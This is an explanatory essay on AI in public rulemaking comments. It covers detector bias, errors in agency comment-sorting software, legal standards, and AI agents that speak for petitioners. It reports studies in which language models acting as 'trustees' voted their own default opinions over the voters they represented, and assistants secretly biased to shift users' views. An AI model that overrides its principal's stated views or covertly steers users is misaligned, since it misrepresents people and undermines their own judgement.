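In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. On average the detectors labelled 61 percent of these essays as machine-written, yet they made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share labelled machine-written fell to about 12 percent, so a second-language writer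 could look more human by using AI. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) argues that institutions that adopt detectors systematically disadvantage such writers.

The best detectors are now much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and one free one on texts of many kinds and lengths. Pangram, a commercial product, almost never mistook human writing for machine writing or the reverse, even on passages under 50 words and on text that other software had altered to seem human. It was the only one that could keep false alarms to 0.5 percent without missing much machine writing. These results are for writing in general, so an agency would still need to check the false-alarm rate for second-language commenters before relying on Pangram.

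People can also learn to recognize machine-written text with practice. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave 300 articles to five people who often used language models for their own writing. The majority's judgment was wrong on only one article. Weiss's volunteers may have failed partly because hardly anyone had read much machine-written text in 2019. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so accuracy on today's models is less certain.

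Even a detector with a low error rate can mislabel many messages in a large docket. If people had written all 20,000 of the South Coast emails, a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent would flag about 100 of them. The district examined the emails' language patterns and metadata (the technical records attached to each message) but, according to Planning Magazine, did not definitively conclude that AI had written them.

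### Why a perfect detector would answer the wrong question

The official needs to know whether a real person authorised the message. Even a detector that never made a mistake would only identify what produced the words, which is not one of the five facts.

Imagine that Ana's housing board receives 1,000 comments, and that nobody authorised 300 of them.

| | Authorised | Not authorised |
| --- | --- | --- |
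| Machine-written | 350 | 200 |
| Human-written | 350 | 100 |

The perfect detector flags 550 comments. If the board throws these out, it loses 350 authorised comments, including Ana's, and keeps 100 unauthorised ones. A flag is weak evidence that a comment is unauthorised. AI wrote two-thirds of the unauthorised comments and half of the authorised ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.33, so a flag raises the probability only from 30 percent to 36 percent. If enough petitioners start using AI that it drafts two-thirds of the authorised comments too, the ratio falls to 1 and a flag no longer changes the probability.

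The detector also can't determine whether the person or the AI supplied the substance. Ana's assistant might write polished paragraphs from two conditions she gave it, or it might invent the conditions itself, and the text could be identical in both cases.

Proposed laws can blur the same distinction. A California bill, SB 1159, would clarify that AI systems are not "persons" under the state's open-meeting and public records laws. Planning Magazine describes it as allowing agencies to ignore feedback generated by AI. But Ana is a person, so a rule about who counts as a commenter doesn't necessarily exclude her AI-drafted comment.

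The text of a message can't prove who sent it, even when it includes a claim about the sender. McKenna found 106 complaints containing the same sentence, "This is from me and not a credit repair company". In California and North Carolina, people asked those named and learned that names had been misused. In Ohio, reporters looked the names up and grew more suspicious. None of them had to work out whether a machine had written the text.

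## What happens to people's views when an official's software reads them?

Once Ana's comment reaches the docket, the housing board's staff have several thousand comments to get through before the vote. Software can group similar comments for them, tag each one with a theme and a side, summarise the groups, and draft the replies that an agency publishes with its decision. Ana is unlikely to notice a mistake in any of these steps, because her comment is still in the docket exactly as her assistant wrote it.

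### What agencies have automated

ProPublica notes that federal agencies have used AI for years to categorise public comments. Lee reported that the CDC and the Department of Transportation now also use it to label a commenter's side or sentiment. EPA has announced a tool to sort comments and says it still requires human supervision throughout, according to Ascher and Lewis in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*. The White House budget office has explored sorting comments into topic "buckets", writes Skerry (2026) in *Don’t Believe the Hype*, a memo for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes all use of AI in rulemaking. The British government's Consult tool groups consultation responses by theme.

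Other proposals go much further. In summer 2025 the Washington Post obtained a plan by DOGE, the Trump administration's now-disbanded cost-cutting office, to rescind half of all federal regulations using AI. The plan would have automated the research, the writing and the analysis of comments. DOGE associates also built a tool called SweetREX. Public Citizen says the tool could analyse hundreds of thousands of comments and draft the final rule, with human oversight at the agency's discretion. A post on Notice & Comment refers to its use by the housing department and the CFPB.

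It is hard to find out how often agencies use AI to answer comments. The National Student Legal Defense Network sued the Department of Education in October 2025 to make it disclose its use of AI in rulemaking. The group alleges that the department appears to have used AI to review and answer comments.

AEI's *AI Generated Regulation Not Ready for Prime Time Yet* (2025) describes an early attempt to have Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, write a final transport rule from the proposed rule and every comment on it. The attempt went badly, but models have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence about current ones.

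### Ana's comment goes through the software

Suppose Ana's comment reads: "I don't mind heat pumps, but I can't afford higher rent, and I can't go a week without hot water while you install them." The table lists each step the board's software takes in processing her comment, with an error that could happen at that step.

| Step | What the software might do | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grouping | Treat it as a copy of the tenants' group's letter, so that staff never see what Ana added | Missed point |
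| Tagging by side | Label it "oppose", because most of the words are complaints | Wrong side |
| Tagging by side | Label it "support", with no record of the rent or the hot water | Lost condition |
| Summarising | Fold the hot water, which few tenants mentioned, into "concerns about cost" | Merged minority view |
| Drafting replies | Write that tenants broadly welcomed the rule, and cite her comment | Invented support |

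The fault for losing the condition may lie with whoever chose the labels rather than with the software. If the only labels are "support", "oppose" and "neutral", as in the CDC's tool, none of them fits what Ana wrote, and a careful human would have the same trouble.

Counting comments on the wrong side can badly distort a total when opinion is lopsided. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued a rule that makes some career civil servants easier to dismiss. OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026) reports that the agency received 40,500 comments, about 94 percent opposed, 5 percent supportive and 1 percent neutral or mixed. OPM's digest of the comments doesn't identify who or what labelled them, and staff may have done it by hand. If software had labelled them and mistaken one opposing comment in twenty for a supportive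 one, about 1,900 opposing comments would have been added to the roughly 2,000 supportive ones, almost doubling the rule's apparent support.

### Summaries under-represent minority views

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is the largest test of AI summaries of public opinion described here. For the study, 3,000 Americans wrote opinions on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, with 300 people answering each question. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, then wrote 750 summaries from sets of these opinions. A separate group of 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on a question, then rated from 1 to 5 how well a summary represented that opinion, how informative and neutral the summary was, and how well it would suit a decision-maker.

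The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 models against the original 3,000 opinions. The summaries consistently under-represented minority positions. The order in which a model received the opinions also affected the result.

These findings depend on DeliberationJudge, whose scores correlated only about 0.48 with people's ratings (1 would be perfect). That's enough to take the direction of the bias seriously, but I wouldn't rely much on its exact size.

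The general-purpose models the researchers tried as judges did worse, and none had a correlation with people's ratings above 0.4. A second chatbot therefore gives an agency a weak check on whether the first one's summary is fair.

A summary has to leave things out, but an agency isn't running a poll, so it may be wrong to give each point space in proportion to how many people raise it. If 2 percent of tenants mention hot water, their proportional share of a 1,000-word summary is 20 words. Marcum and Paine, who both had to read and answer public comments in earlier federal jobs, warn that a high count can hide the few comments with information that would improve the rule. A tenant who explains that the installation schedule leaves a building without hot water for a week may deserve more space than a thousand who say they like the plan.

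### Speakers in the middle of a debate

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) shows the effect of order more clearly. The researchers had five models summarise debates from the European Parliament. Standard scoring methods compare the overall meaning of a summary with the original, so a summary that turns a speaker's opposition into support can still score well. The researchers instead compared what each summary attributed to each speaker with what that person had said, which let them distinguish leaving a speaker out from misreporting them.

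The models systematically left out people who spoke in the middle of a debate. They also represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully. They represented left-of-centre parties better than other parties, mainly because they left out the other parties more often.

Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" made no difference. Breaking up the task did:

1. The model summarises each speech separately on a fixed form, with a headline, the issue, the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and two or three quotations.
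2. In the longer version of the method, it then combines all the positions into one summary, all the arguments into another, and so on.
3. It writes the summary of the debate from these shorter texts.

This significantly reduced the disadvantage of speaking in the middle for all five models, but the gaps between parties and languages remained. Earlier research cited in the paper found that summarising step by step improved summaries of scientific papers but worsened summaries of every other kind of text tested. Cunningham and colleagues think it works when the steps follow a meaningful structure, as their form does, so an agency would need to test it on real comments before relying on it.

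If the board pastes 4,000 comments into a model at once, a tenant's comment may be less likely to appear in the summary if it is number 2,000, in the middle of the docket, than if it is number 12. Filling in a form for each comment would avoid that, and the board could add a line for conditions so that Ana's two aren't lost when her comment is reduced to a label.

### The same complaint in different words

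Two people can also make the same point in different words and get different treatment. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested this with consumer complaints from the CFPB's public database. Two models were told to keep every fact and rewrite each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, education and social status. Three AI systems then chose among no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. Two were OpenAI models, and the third, Jev, gives a probability for each option. The main results come from 1,000 complaints that Priest had held back for a final test.

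| System | Pairs of versions with different decisions about money | Complaints whose 36 versions didn't all get the same decision about money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

So rewording a complaint seldom changed the decision, but it mattered quite often for complainants with a plausible claim to money. The percentages in the first column look more reassuring than they are because the systems seldom awarded money at all. GPT-4o-mini awarded it in 8.6 percent of cases, which implies that at least one version won money in about 10.5 percent of pairs. In more than a third of those pairs, the other version won none.

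Differences between groups were much smaller. Complaints whose style suggested an older, college-educated or higher-status writer did slightly better, but on the held-back complaints, the rate of monetary awards never differed between groups by more than half a percentage point. All three systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to changes in the relevant facts than to style.

Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education and status gaps by around 90 percent, but reversed two of Jev's gaps. It didn't make individual decisions detectably more stable, perhaps because a standardised version is still one more wording. Some of the 36 versions changed a fact despite the instructions. One AI auditor flagged 3.3 percent of them and another flagged 11.7 percent. Most of the instability remained after Priest excluded the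 flagged versions.

Choosing a remedy differs from tagging a comment, but a small change of wording could change the label on a comment like Ana's, which starts with "I don't mind" and goes on to "I can't". If the board only counts labels, errors in opposite directions will partly cancel out, but if staff use the labels to decide which comments to read, they may never read a mislabelled one.

Priest varied the writing style but not the writer's stated identity. There doesn't seem to be a published audit of comment-reading software that changes only the commenter's name or job. The results of changing a name would be easy to interpret, since a summary shouldn't change when "Ana" becomes "Andrew". The results of changing a job would be harder to interpret, because a heating engineer's remark about installation times is better evidence than a passer-by's.

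Newer models have surpassed those used in all three studies. They may make fewer of these errors, but an agency can't assume so without testing its own system.

### Why let software read comments at all?

Reading OPM's 40,500 comments at two minutes each would take one person 1,350 hours, or about eight months of full-time work. Staff may skim or read only a sample, and they are unlikely to read the three-hundredth comment of the week as carefully as the first. Software can process them all in hours. Aida, who is sceptical of heavy use of AI, accepts that it could free officials to concentrate on the substance of a rule and send more individual replies.

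Software is also easier to test than a person. Priest could run 36 versions of one complaint through the same system, whereas a contractor would soon notice the repetition. Many agencies already pay contractors to read and summarise comments, usually without publishing any error rate, so the fair comparison for software is with those contractors rather than with an official who reads everything.

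Aida's main objection is that officials find flaws in their own proposals by reading and answering critics. Someone who must write a defence of a rule may discover that it doesn't hold up, and a junior employee told to rebut a comment may come to agree with it. An agency could remove that chance by prompting a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments", and even a neutral prompt might produce one-sided replies, because models tend to agree with the people who use them. Some scholars reply that agencies become attached to their proposals before any comments arrive, even without AI. Aida considers the evidence for this unclear and thinks heavy use of AI could make the problem far worse.

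This objection is much stronger against using software to draft replies than against using it to sort comments. An official who uses software to find the 80 comments about hot water and then reads them has probably learned more than one who skimmed a random tenth of the docket, but an official who approves 80 machine-written replies may have learned nothing.

The usual safeguard is for a person to check the output. Skerry argues that properly checking an AI-built rulemaking record, including what the tool missed, would probably take longer than having experts do the work. That may be true of checking everything, but staff can estimate an error rate from a few hundred comments. A bigger problem is that they may not have the time. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable'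 due to cuts*). The official was talking about AI in general, not public comments, but an agency that adopts software because it has lost staff will also struggle to find people to check it.

### Has an agency "considered" a comment that nobody read?

The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to consider the comments, but the official who signs the rule can rely on staff summaries instead of reading every one. However, the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to regulations, has said that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments.

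One way to apply this to AI is to ask only whether the decision-maker received a fair account. An accurate machine summary would then be acceptable, and a skewed one would be unlawful whether a person or a machine wrote it. The other way is to require that a person engage with the comments, in which case even a perfect summary wouldn't be enough. Ascher and Lewis lean towards the second. They argue that an agency might well violate the Act if it relied on a model's work "without independent human effort to review and consider comments". But they admit that the limits of the court's rule are far from clear, and they expect litigation over them.

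When agencies receive form letters, they can skip the identical copies, but someone reads the text once. With software, even a unique comment can go unread by any person. Ana's two sentences might affect a label, a count and a line in a summary without anybody at the board seeing them.

Some plans would fail under either approach. According to Ascher and Lewis, DOGE's plan allowed 0.01 seconds of human review per comment. At that rate, a person would finish OPM's 40,500 comments in under seven minutes. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal to deregulate.

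Courts might also apply the doctrine that disqualifies an official who has an "unalterably closed mind" about a rule. The standard is so demanding that Ascher and Lewis know of no case that has met it. They suggest that AI could change this, because a prompt can fix the conclusion in advance. Challengers can rarely prove what an official was thinking, but a written instruction to reject all criticism would be in the agency's files.

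### The minimum standards that Ascher and Lewis propose

Ascher and Lewis work at Governing for Impact, a legal policy group. The first of their standards comes from older cases about mathematical models, in which courts required agencies to explain a model's assumptions and defend its methods. The others come from the general duties to give reasons and consider comments, and from the rule against prejudging a decision. Applied to AI, the standards come to this:

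- The agency explains how it chose and developed the model, how it prompted the model and checked the results, and why it considers them reliable.
- People at the agency reason through the decision themselves and do not just approve a course of action that the model chose.
- People make their own effort to review and consider the comments.
- The agency doesn't set up the system so that it can't recognise a good objection.

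Lee, citing the director of an AI centre at the University of Florida, says it's generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. The comparison with mathematical models also helps with this difficulty. An agency can't explain why a model labelled Ana's comment "oppose", but it can show how often the model gets such comments wrong. Courts could reasonably accept that error rate as part of the explanation.

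Ascher and Lewis call their standards a minimum and their analysis provisional. They had in mind extreme cases in which a model writes the rule and drafts the replies to critics, and a person approves the result without real scrutiny. They leave open how far the standards apply to milder uses, such as a tool that only sorts comments under supervision, although agencies acknowledge these uses most readily.

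### What an agency would have to publish

A court can't enforce any of this if nobody knows that the agency used AI. The law professor Bridget Dooling points out that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and that machine-written text can pass unnoticed, so potential challengers lack the facts to bring a case (article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Congress requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but these general lists don't have to link a tool to a particular rule.

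People can use the comment period to ask an agency how it uses AI. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* describes a comment that Governing for Impact sent to OPM about the same civil service rule that drew 94 percent opposition. The comment asked eleven questions, including which product the agency used, what prompts it entered, what the tool produced, how staff used and checked the output, and whether outsiders had built or run the tool. Ascher thinks agencies probably have to give a reasoned response to comments that make legal and policy arguments for disclosure, but accepts that the law may not require them to disclose every use.

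Buying a tool from a contractor can make disclosure harder. The post on Notice & Comment warns that rulemaking law emphasises transparency, while government purchasing emphasises quick commercial deals, often without a thorough transparency audit. An agency that wants to publish its prompts and test results would need to secure that right before signing the contract.

To let outsiders check how it read a docket, an agency would need to publish at least four things.

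Publishing the agency's **prompts** would reveal any instruction to rebut every critic. It would also reveal subtler choices, such as asking for "the main concerns", which can lead a model to drop rare ones. The agency should name the model and version too. A campaign could tailor its letters to a published prompt, so it may be better to release prompts when the comment period closes.

Readers need the full list of categories, their definitions and what the agency counted. OPM's total of 40,500 includes 4,940 attributed to commenters who said they were writing for more than one person. One of them claimed to represent 3,200 submissions, about 8 percent of the total. The digest doesn't explain whether the percentages for and against count that comment once or 3,200 times. OPM also set aside several comments as out of scope or "vague or incomplete". Outsiders should be able to see what went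 into a category like that, because software could easily put a valid but awkwardly written objection there.

The board needs a separate error rate for each kind of comment, because a single accuracy figure can hide errors in the less common kinds. Suppose 900 of 1,000 tenants flatly oppose the heat pump rule and 100 accept it on conditions, as Ana does. Software that labels all the opponents correctly but gets half of the conditional comments wrong is 95 percent accurate. To measure the separate rates, people have to label a random sample of comments without seeing the software's answers. The sample has to include comments that the software marked "oppose", since that is where the missing conditional ones would be. Skerry wants agencies to publish evaluations that compare AI systems with human alternatives, which would also show whether contractors do any better.

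**Each claim in the summary should link to its comments.** If the board member reads that "some tenants worry about losing hot water during installation", she should be able to open the comments behind that sentence and check whether they make the point. This would expose invented support but not missed points, because the summary wouldn't link to comments the software overlooked. To expose missed points, the agency also has to publish the links in the other direction, so that anyone can look up a comment and see its labels and where, if anywhere, it appears in the summary.

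Legislators' offices have no such obligations, because the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply to Congress. Constituent mail also has no public docket where people could check whether their letters were sorted correctly.

If the board published its labels and Ana found her comment under "oppose", she could write back and correct it without needing to understand the model. But the board would have to publish the labels before the vote, whereas OPM published its tally in the same document as the final rule.

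## How well can an AI agent say what the person behind it wants?

If the housing board publishes the labels its software gives to comments, Ana can check how the software interpreted hers. But her assistant wrote that comment, and if the assistant misstated her view, the board will misunderstand what she wants even if it interprets the comment correctly.

An AI agent can write down what a person said, draft a statement from her answers to its questions, or predict what she would say. Which of these it does determines what she can confirm afterwards.

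When the assistant writes down Ana's remark about rent and hot water, she can compare the draft with what she remembers saying. If it interviews her, it may bring out things she would not have thought to mention, such as whether she would accept slightly higher rent in return for lower heating bills. She can check that it reported her answers correctly, but she is less likely to notice a question it never asked. If it predicts her view from her age, income and politics, she has said nothing to compare the draft with. She can only decide whether she agrees with it, and she may be forming an opinion on the subject for the first time.

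### People approve drafts that change how they come across

Writing down what someone said sounds like the safest method, but AI drafts usually do more than transcribe. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, measured the difference. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political propositions, in these steps:

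1. The writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph.
2. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT received one of the three and wrote its own paragraph.
3. The writer edited the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then said which paragraph they preferred.
4. About 10,000 readers, who did not know that AI was involved, rated the paragraphs and the people behind them.

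Readers rated the AI-assisted writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. They also thought these writers were less angry, better educated, richer and more likely to be native English speakers. An official who reads an AI-assisted comment could easily misjudge how strongly the petitioner feels.

The writers could have corrected this, but they edited only 23 percent of the AI's paragraphs, mostly lightly. They preferred the AI's version to their own 63 percent of the time, and in just over half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. They may sometimes have been right, since someone who writes awkwardly can sound less sure than she is. But most writers said they didn't want AI to make their political views seem more extreme.

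Neither warning the writers about distortion nor telling the model to preserve the writer's stance made a reliable difference. Röttger and colleagues cut the exaggeration by about 55 percent by generating several drafts and using a specially trained model to pick the one closest to the writer's own stance. But the share of writers who preferred the AI's version fell from 58.9 to 48.8 percent, so companies that sell writing assistants have little reason to adopt the method.

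The distortion was about half as large when the model started from the writer's full paragraph as when it had only a rating or bullet points. So Ana would do better to explain her view at length than to tap "oppose" and let the assistant fill in the rest. She also has more at stake than a paid participant assigned a random topic, so she might read the draft more carefully.

Even light editing can change the opinion a text expresses. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for the cars. Claude Haiku, a small model told to fix only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, nearly the opposite, and dropped the "perhaps".

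### An agent that interviews you and then argues for you

An *AI representative* is an AI agent that uses information about a person to state or argue that person's views, or to vote on their behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested such representatives with 746 Americans, using quotas to match the population on age, gender, race and political affiliation. The task was to divide a budget among four priorities in AI policy. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limiting government surveillance and letting people own their personal data.

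Each participant went through three processes in random order:

- **Direct discussion.** The participant debated the budget with four AI agents that played invented people.
- **AI representative.** An agent asked the participant three questions, then took their place in the debate.
- **Single AI.** One model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without any debate.

Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the representative and 6.1 for the single AI. The representative closed 68 percent of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion on a longer satisfaction questionnaire, and 82 percent of the gap on fairness. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said.

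That last result is encouraging, but it measures how people felt about their agents. Nobody compared an agent's arguments with what the participant would have said in the same debate. People can also feel well represented by something they had no part in. In an earlier stage of the research, Anthis and colleagues asked simulated people to each name the rule they most wanted in a policy on groups of AI agents. The simulated people found that rule in their own group's policy 90 percent of the time, and in the policy of a group they had not joined 69 percent of the time. So Ana might say she is happy with the board's final rule even if her assistant had no influence on it.

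People also change their minds during a debate. Participants' preferred budgets moved by 15.4 percentage points on average when they took part themselves, and by 13.9 when an agent took part for them. Some of this movement may just be people answering inconsistently. But an agent that works from a short interview could keep defending a position its owner would have dropped after hearing the other side.

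An agent's manner affects the outcome too. Anthis and colleagues ran thousands of debates on behalf of simulated people, and the final budget came closer to a person's preference if their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less or asked for specific percentages. In a set of debates that used only Google's models, asking for specific percentages brought the budget about 2.5 points closer on a 100-point scale. Having a representative in the debate at all brought it about 6.2 points closer. One participant complained that their agent had been "steamrolled". Ana's influence could therefore depend on a setting that she doesn't know about but a well-informed lobbyist adjusts.

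### Predicting the choices of strangers

The best-known test of prediction comes from Brazil. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) includes this experiment, first published in a 2024 paper. During the 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers used a website to choose between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. One choice might be between investing in renewable energy and expanding a subsidised pharmacy scheme. The volunteers made 8,719 choices among 67 policies.

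The researchers trained language models on the choices of half the volunteers, along with their age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The models then predicted the other half's choices from those characteristics alone. LLaMA-2 was right 76.7 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon 69 to 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The models had learned more than party loyalty. In most comparisons, they did better than a rule that always predicts people will choose their own candidate's policies. They also correctly predicted 65 to 77 percent of choices between two policies from the same candidate, which that rule can't predict.

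Newer models would probably do better, but any model used this way makes the same prediction for two people with the same age, sex, education, location and politics. If Ana and her neighbour match on all of these but disagree about heat pumps, the prediction is wrong for one of them. An agent that had read Ana's messages would have more information about her, but this experiment didn't test one.

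Accuracy per choice also makes an agent seem more reliable than it would feel to the person it represents, because errors add up over several choices. If errors were independent, an agent that was right 76.7 percent of the time would get ten choices in a row right for only about 7 percent of people.

Predictions are more useful for estimating what a whole group wants than what one person wants. The views of a random 5 percent of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in how popular the policies were among all 267. When the researchers added a model's predictions for some of the others, the figure rose to about 75 percent. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a total if they aren't all in the same direction.

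### How 76 percent accuracy can erase the opposition

In the Brazilian experiment, all six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. These gaps remained after the researchers balanced the training data to include equal numbers from each group.

Suppose 1,000 tenants have AI agents that predict their views on the heat pump rule. The 800 better-off tenants support it, and the 200 poorest oppose it because of the rent. The agents predict 95 percent of the better-off tenants correctly but assume that all the poorest ones support the rule. They are then right about 760 of the 1,000 tenants, or 76 percent, which is about as accurate as LLaMA-2. The board would see 960 supporters and 40 opponents, but all 40 would actually be supporters, and the 200 real opponents would be counted as supporters.

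This is an extreme case, but developers of AI representatives and agencies that use sorting software should both report separate error rates for each group. The direction of the errors also matters, because an agent that always turns poor tenants' opposition into support changes the result, while errors made equally often in both directions add noise.

### A correct prediction is still not permission

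Suppose the agents were right about everyone. A comment that Ana's agent predicted and filed without asking her would still be falsely attributed, because she didn't submit it. The firms that faked consent in the 2017 internet docket must have matched some people's real opinions by chance, and that didn't make those comments genuine. Someone can hold a view and not want it on a public docket under her name, perhaps because her landlord might read it. (How an agent could prove that she had agreed is a separate problem.)

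A prediction also gives the official less new evidence than it seems to. If the agent worked out Ana's view from her age, income and politics, the board could have made the same guess from the area's demographics. Ten thousand such comments would contain no more information about these tenants than the model and the demographic data already did. The board would learn that Ana went a week without hot water only if she had told someone.

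### Saying what Ana wants or doing what is good for her

An agent might also aim to serve Ana's interests instead of repeating her opinion. In political theory, a *delegate* is a representative who acts as their constituents would, while a *trustee* follows their own judgement of what is best. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who gave up his judgement to their opinion would betray them.

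Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles in language models. They had GPT-4o write profiles of 100 invented American voters, and then had four models vote on policies for each voter. As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how good a "yes" and a "no" vote would be for that voter in the short term and in the long term. One version combined the scores with a weight, α, between 0 and 1:

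utility = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

The trustee cast whichever vote had the higher utility. Suppose a model scores a "yes" vote on the heat pump rule at 20 for Ana in the short term and 80 in the long term, and a "no" vote at 60 and 50. If α, the weight on the short-term score, is 0.9, "yes" has a utility of 26 and "no" has 59, so the trustee votes against the rule. If α is 0.1, "yes" has 74 and "no" has 51, so it votes in favour. Ana's scores are the same in both cases, so whoever chooses α in effect chooses her vote.

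The researchers also asked each model for its own *default* answer, with no voter in mind. The table shows how often votes on contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage, matched that default. The trustee figures are for versions that gave most weight to the long term.

| Voter profiles | Delegate | Trustee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Republican | 19% | 62% |
| Independent | 78% | 81% |
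| Democrat | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

As trustees, the models mostly voted for their own opinions. Their votes differed most from the ones they cast as delegates when they represented people who disagreed with them. On average, support for more immigration rose from 59 percent with delegates to 92 percent with trustees.

Fulay and colleagues also found that trustee votes generally moved towards the expert view on five questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and fluoride in water. This is an argument for trustees, but every model's default already matched the experts on those questions, so the experiment can't show whether the models reasoned well about voters' interests or fell back on their defaults. The voters were also invented, so nobody could ask them whether the delegates had predicted their votes correctly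 or the trustees had served them well.

For petitions, the delegate role is the better choice, however good the trustee's judgement. The official already has the job of weighing what is good for people, and needs to know what they think. If trustee agents had quietly corrected the mistaken letters about airbags in the Clinton years, the Department of Transportation wouldn't have known that anyone was afraid. Ana's assistant can still tell her that a heat pump might lower her bills, as long as she decides whether that changes her message.

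### Assistants that change their users' minds

It is hard to tell Ana something useful without influencing her. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment that asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and the researchers had secretly set it to argue for one side.

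People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for it, and the assistant that opposed it had a similar effect in the other direction. People with an assistant wrote 63 percent of their sentences without any help from its suggestions, so they hadn't just accepted everything it offered. Their opinions also appeared to shift. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group.

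*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by several of the same researchers. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. Even people who accepted none of its suggestions shifted. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect, so the influence didn't come only from learning new arguments.

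The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks beforehand and covered four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side. Telling people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

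A smaller study, *Reactive Writers* (2026), suggests why people miss the influence. Researchers interviewed 19 people as they watched replays of their own writing sessions. The paper reports that participants felt in control even while accepting suggestions that brought new topics and framings into their text.

All these assistants were deliberately biased, and the experiments measured opinions only soon after the writing. An ordinary chatbot may change people's opinions much less. But its default opinions aren't neutral, as the trustee experiment showed, and a company or campaign could bias one with hidden instructions, as Jakesch and colleagues did.

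Officials can't detect this kind of influence with later checks. If an assistant talks Ana out of her worry about rent while helping her write a comment, she will approve the comment and confirm it when the board phones her, because it accurately states the opinion she now holds.

### Different people, the same letter

If many petitioners use similar assistants, their messages may also become more alike. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short essays that people wrote for 195 New York Times debates with essays on the same questions by five AI models. It counted a main argument as unique if no other essay in the comparison made substantially the same one, and found that 65.3 percent of the human arguments were unique but only 3.4 percent of the AI ones. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models but only two of the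 nine human writers argued for keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of sterility.

The contrast probably overstates what would happen in a docket. The newspaper presumably invited its writers partly because they would disagree, whereas a few hundred tenants facing the same rule will often share a complaint. The models also wrote these essays from the question alone, without a petitioner's guidance. When the researchers asked for varied answers, a typical model still covered only about half of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five models recovered 98 percent of the arguments that several people had made, but only 68 percent of those that a single person had made. An official looking for new information would most need the arguments that only one person made.

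Giving the model a real writer's main argument, a short biography and a tone made its supporting reasons more varied, but still less varied than those of human writers. For example, Ana's assistant might keep her point about hot water but support it with general remarks about disruption, leaving out that she has small children to bathe.

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites an experiment in which writing with a language model made different people's essays more similar in both wording and content. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes a study of 880,000 texts in which AI made the style more uniform but left the core content the same. If the second result holds for petitions, officials would lose less information about what petitioners want than the essay experiment suggests.

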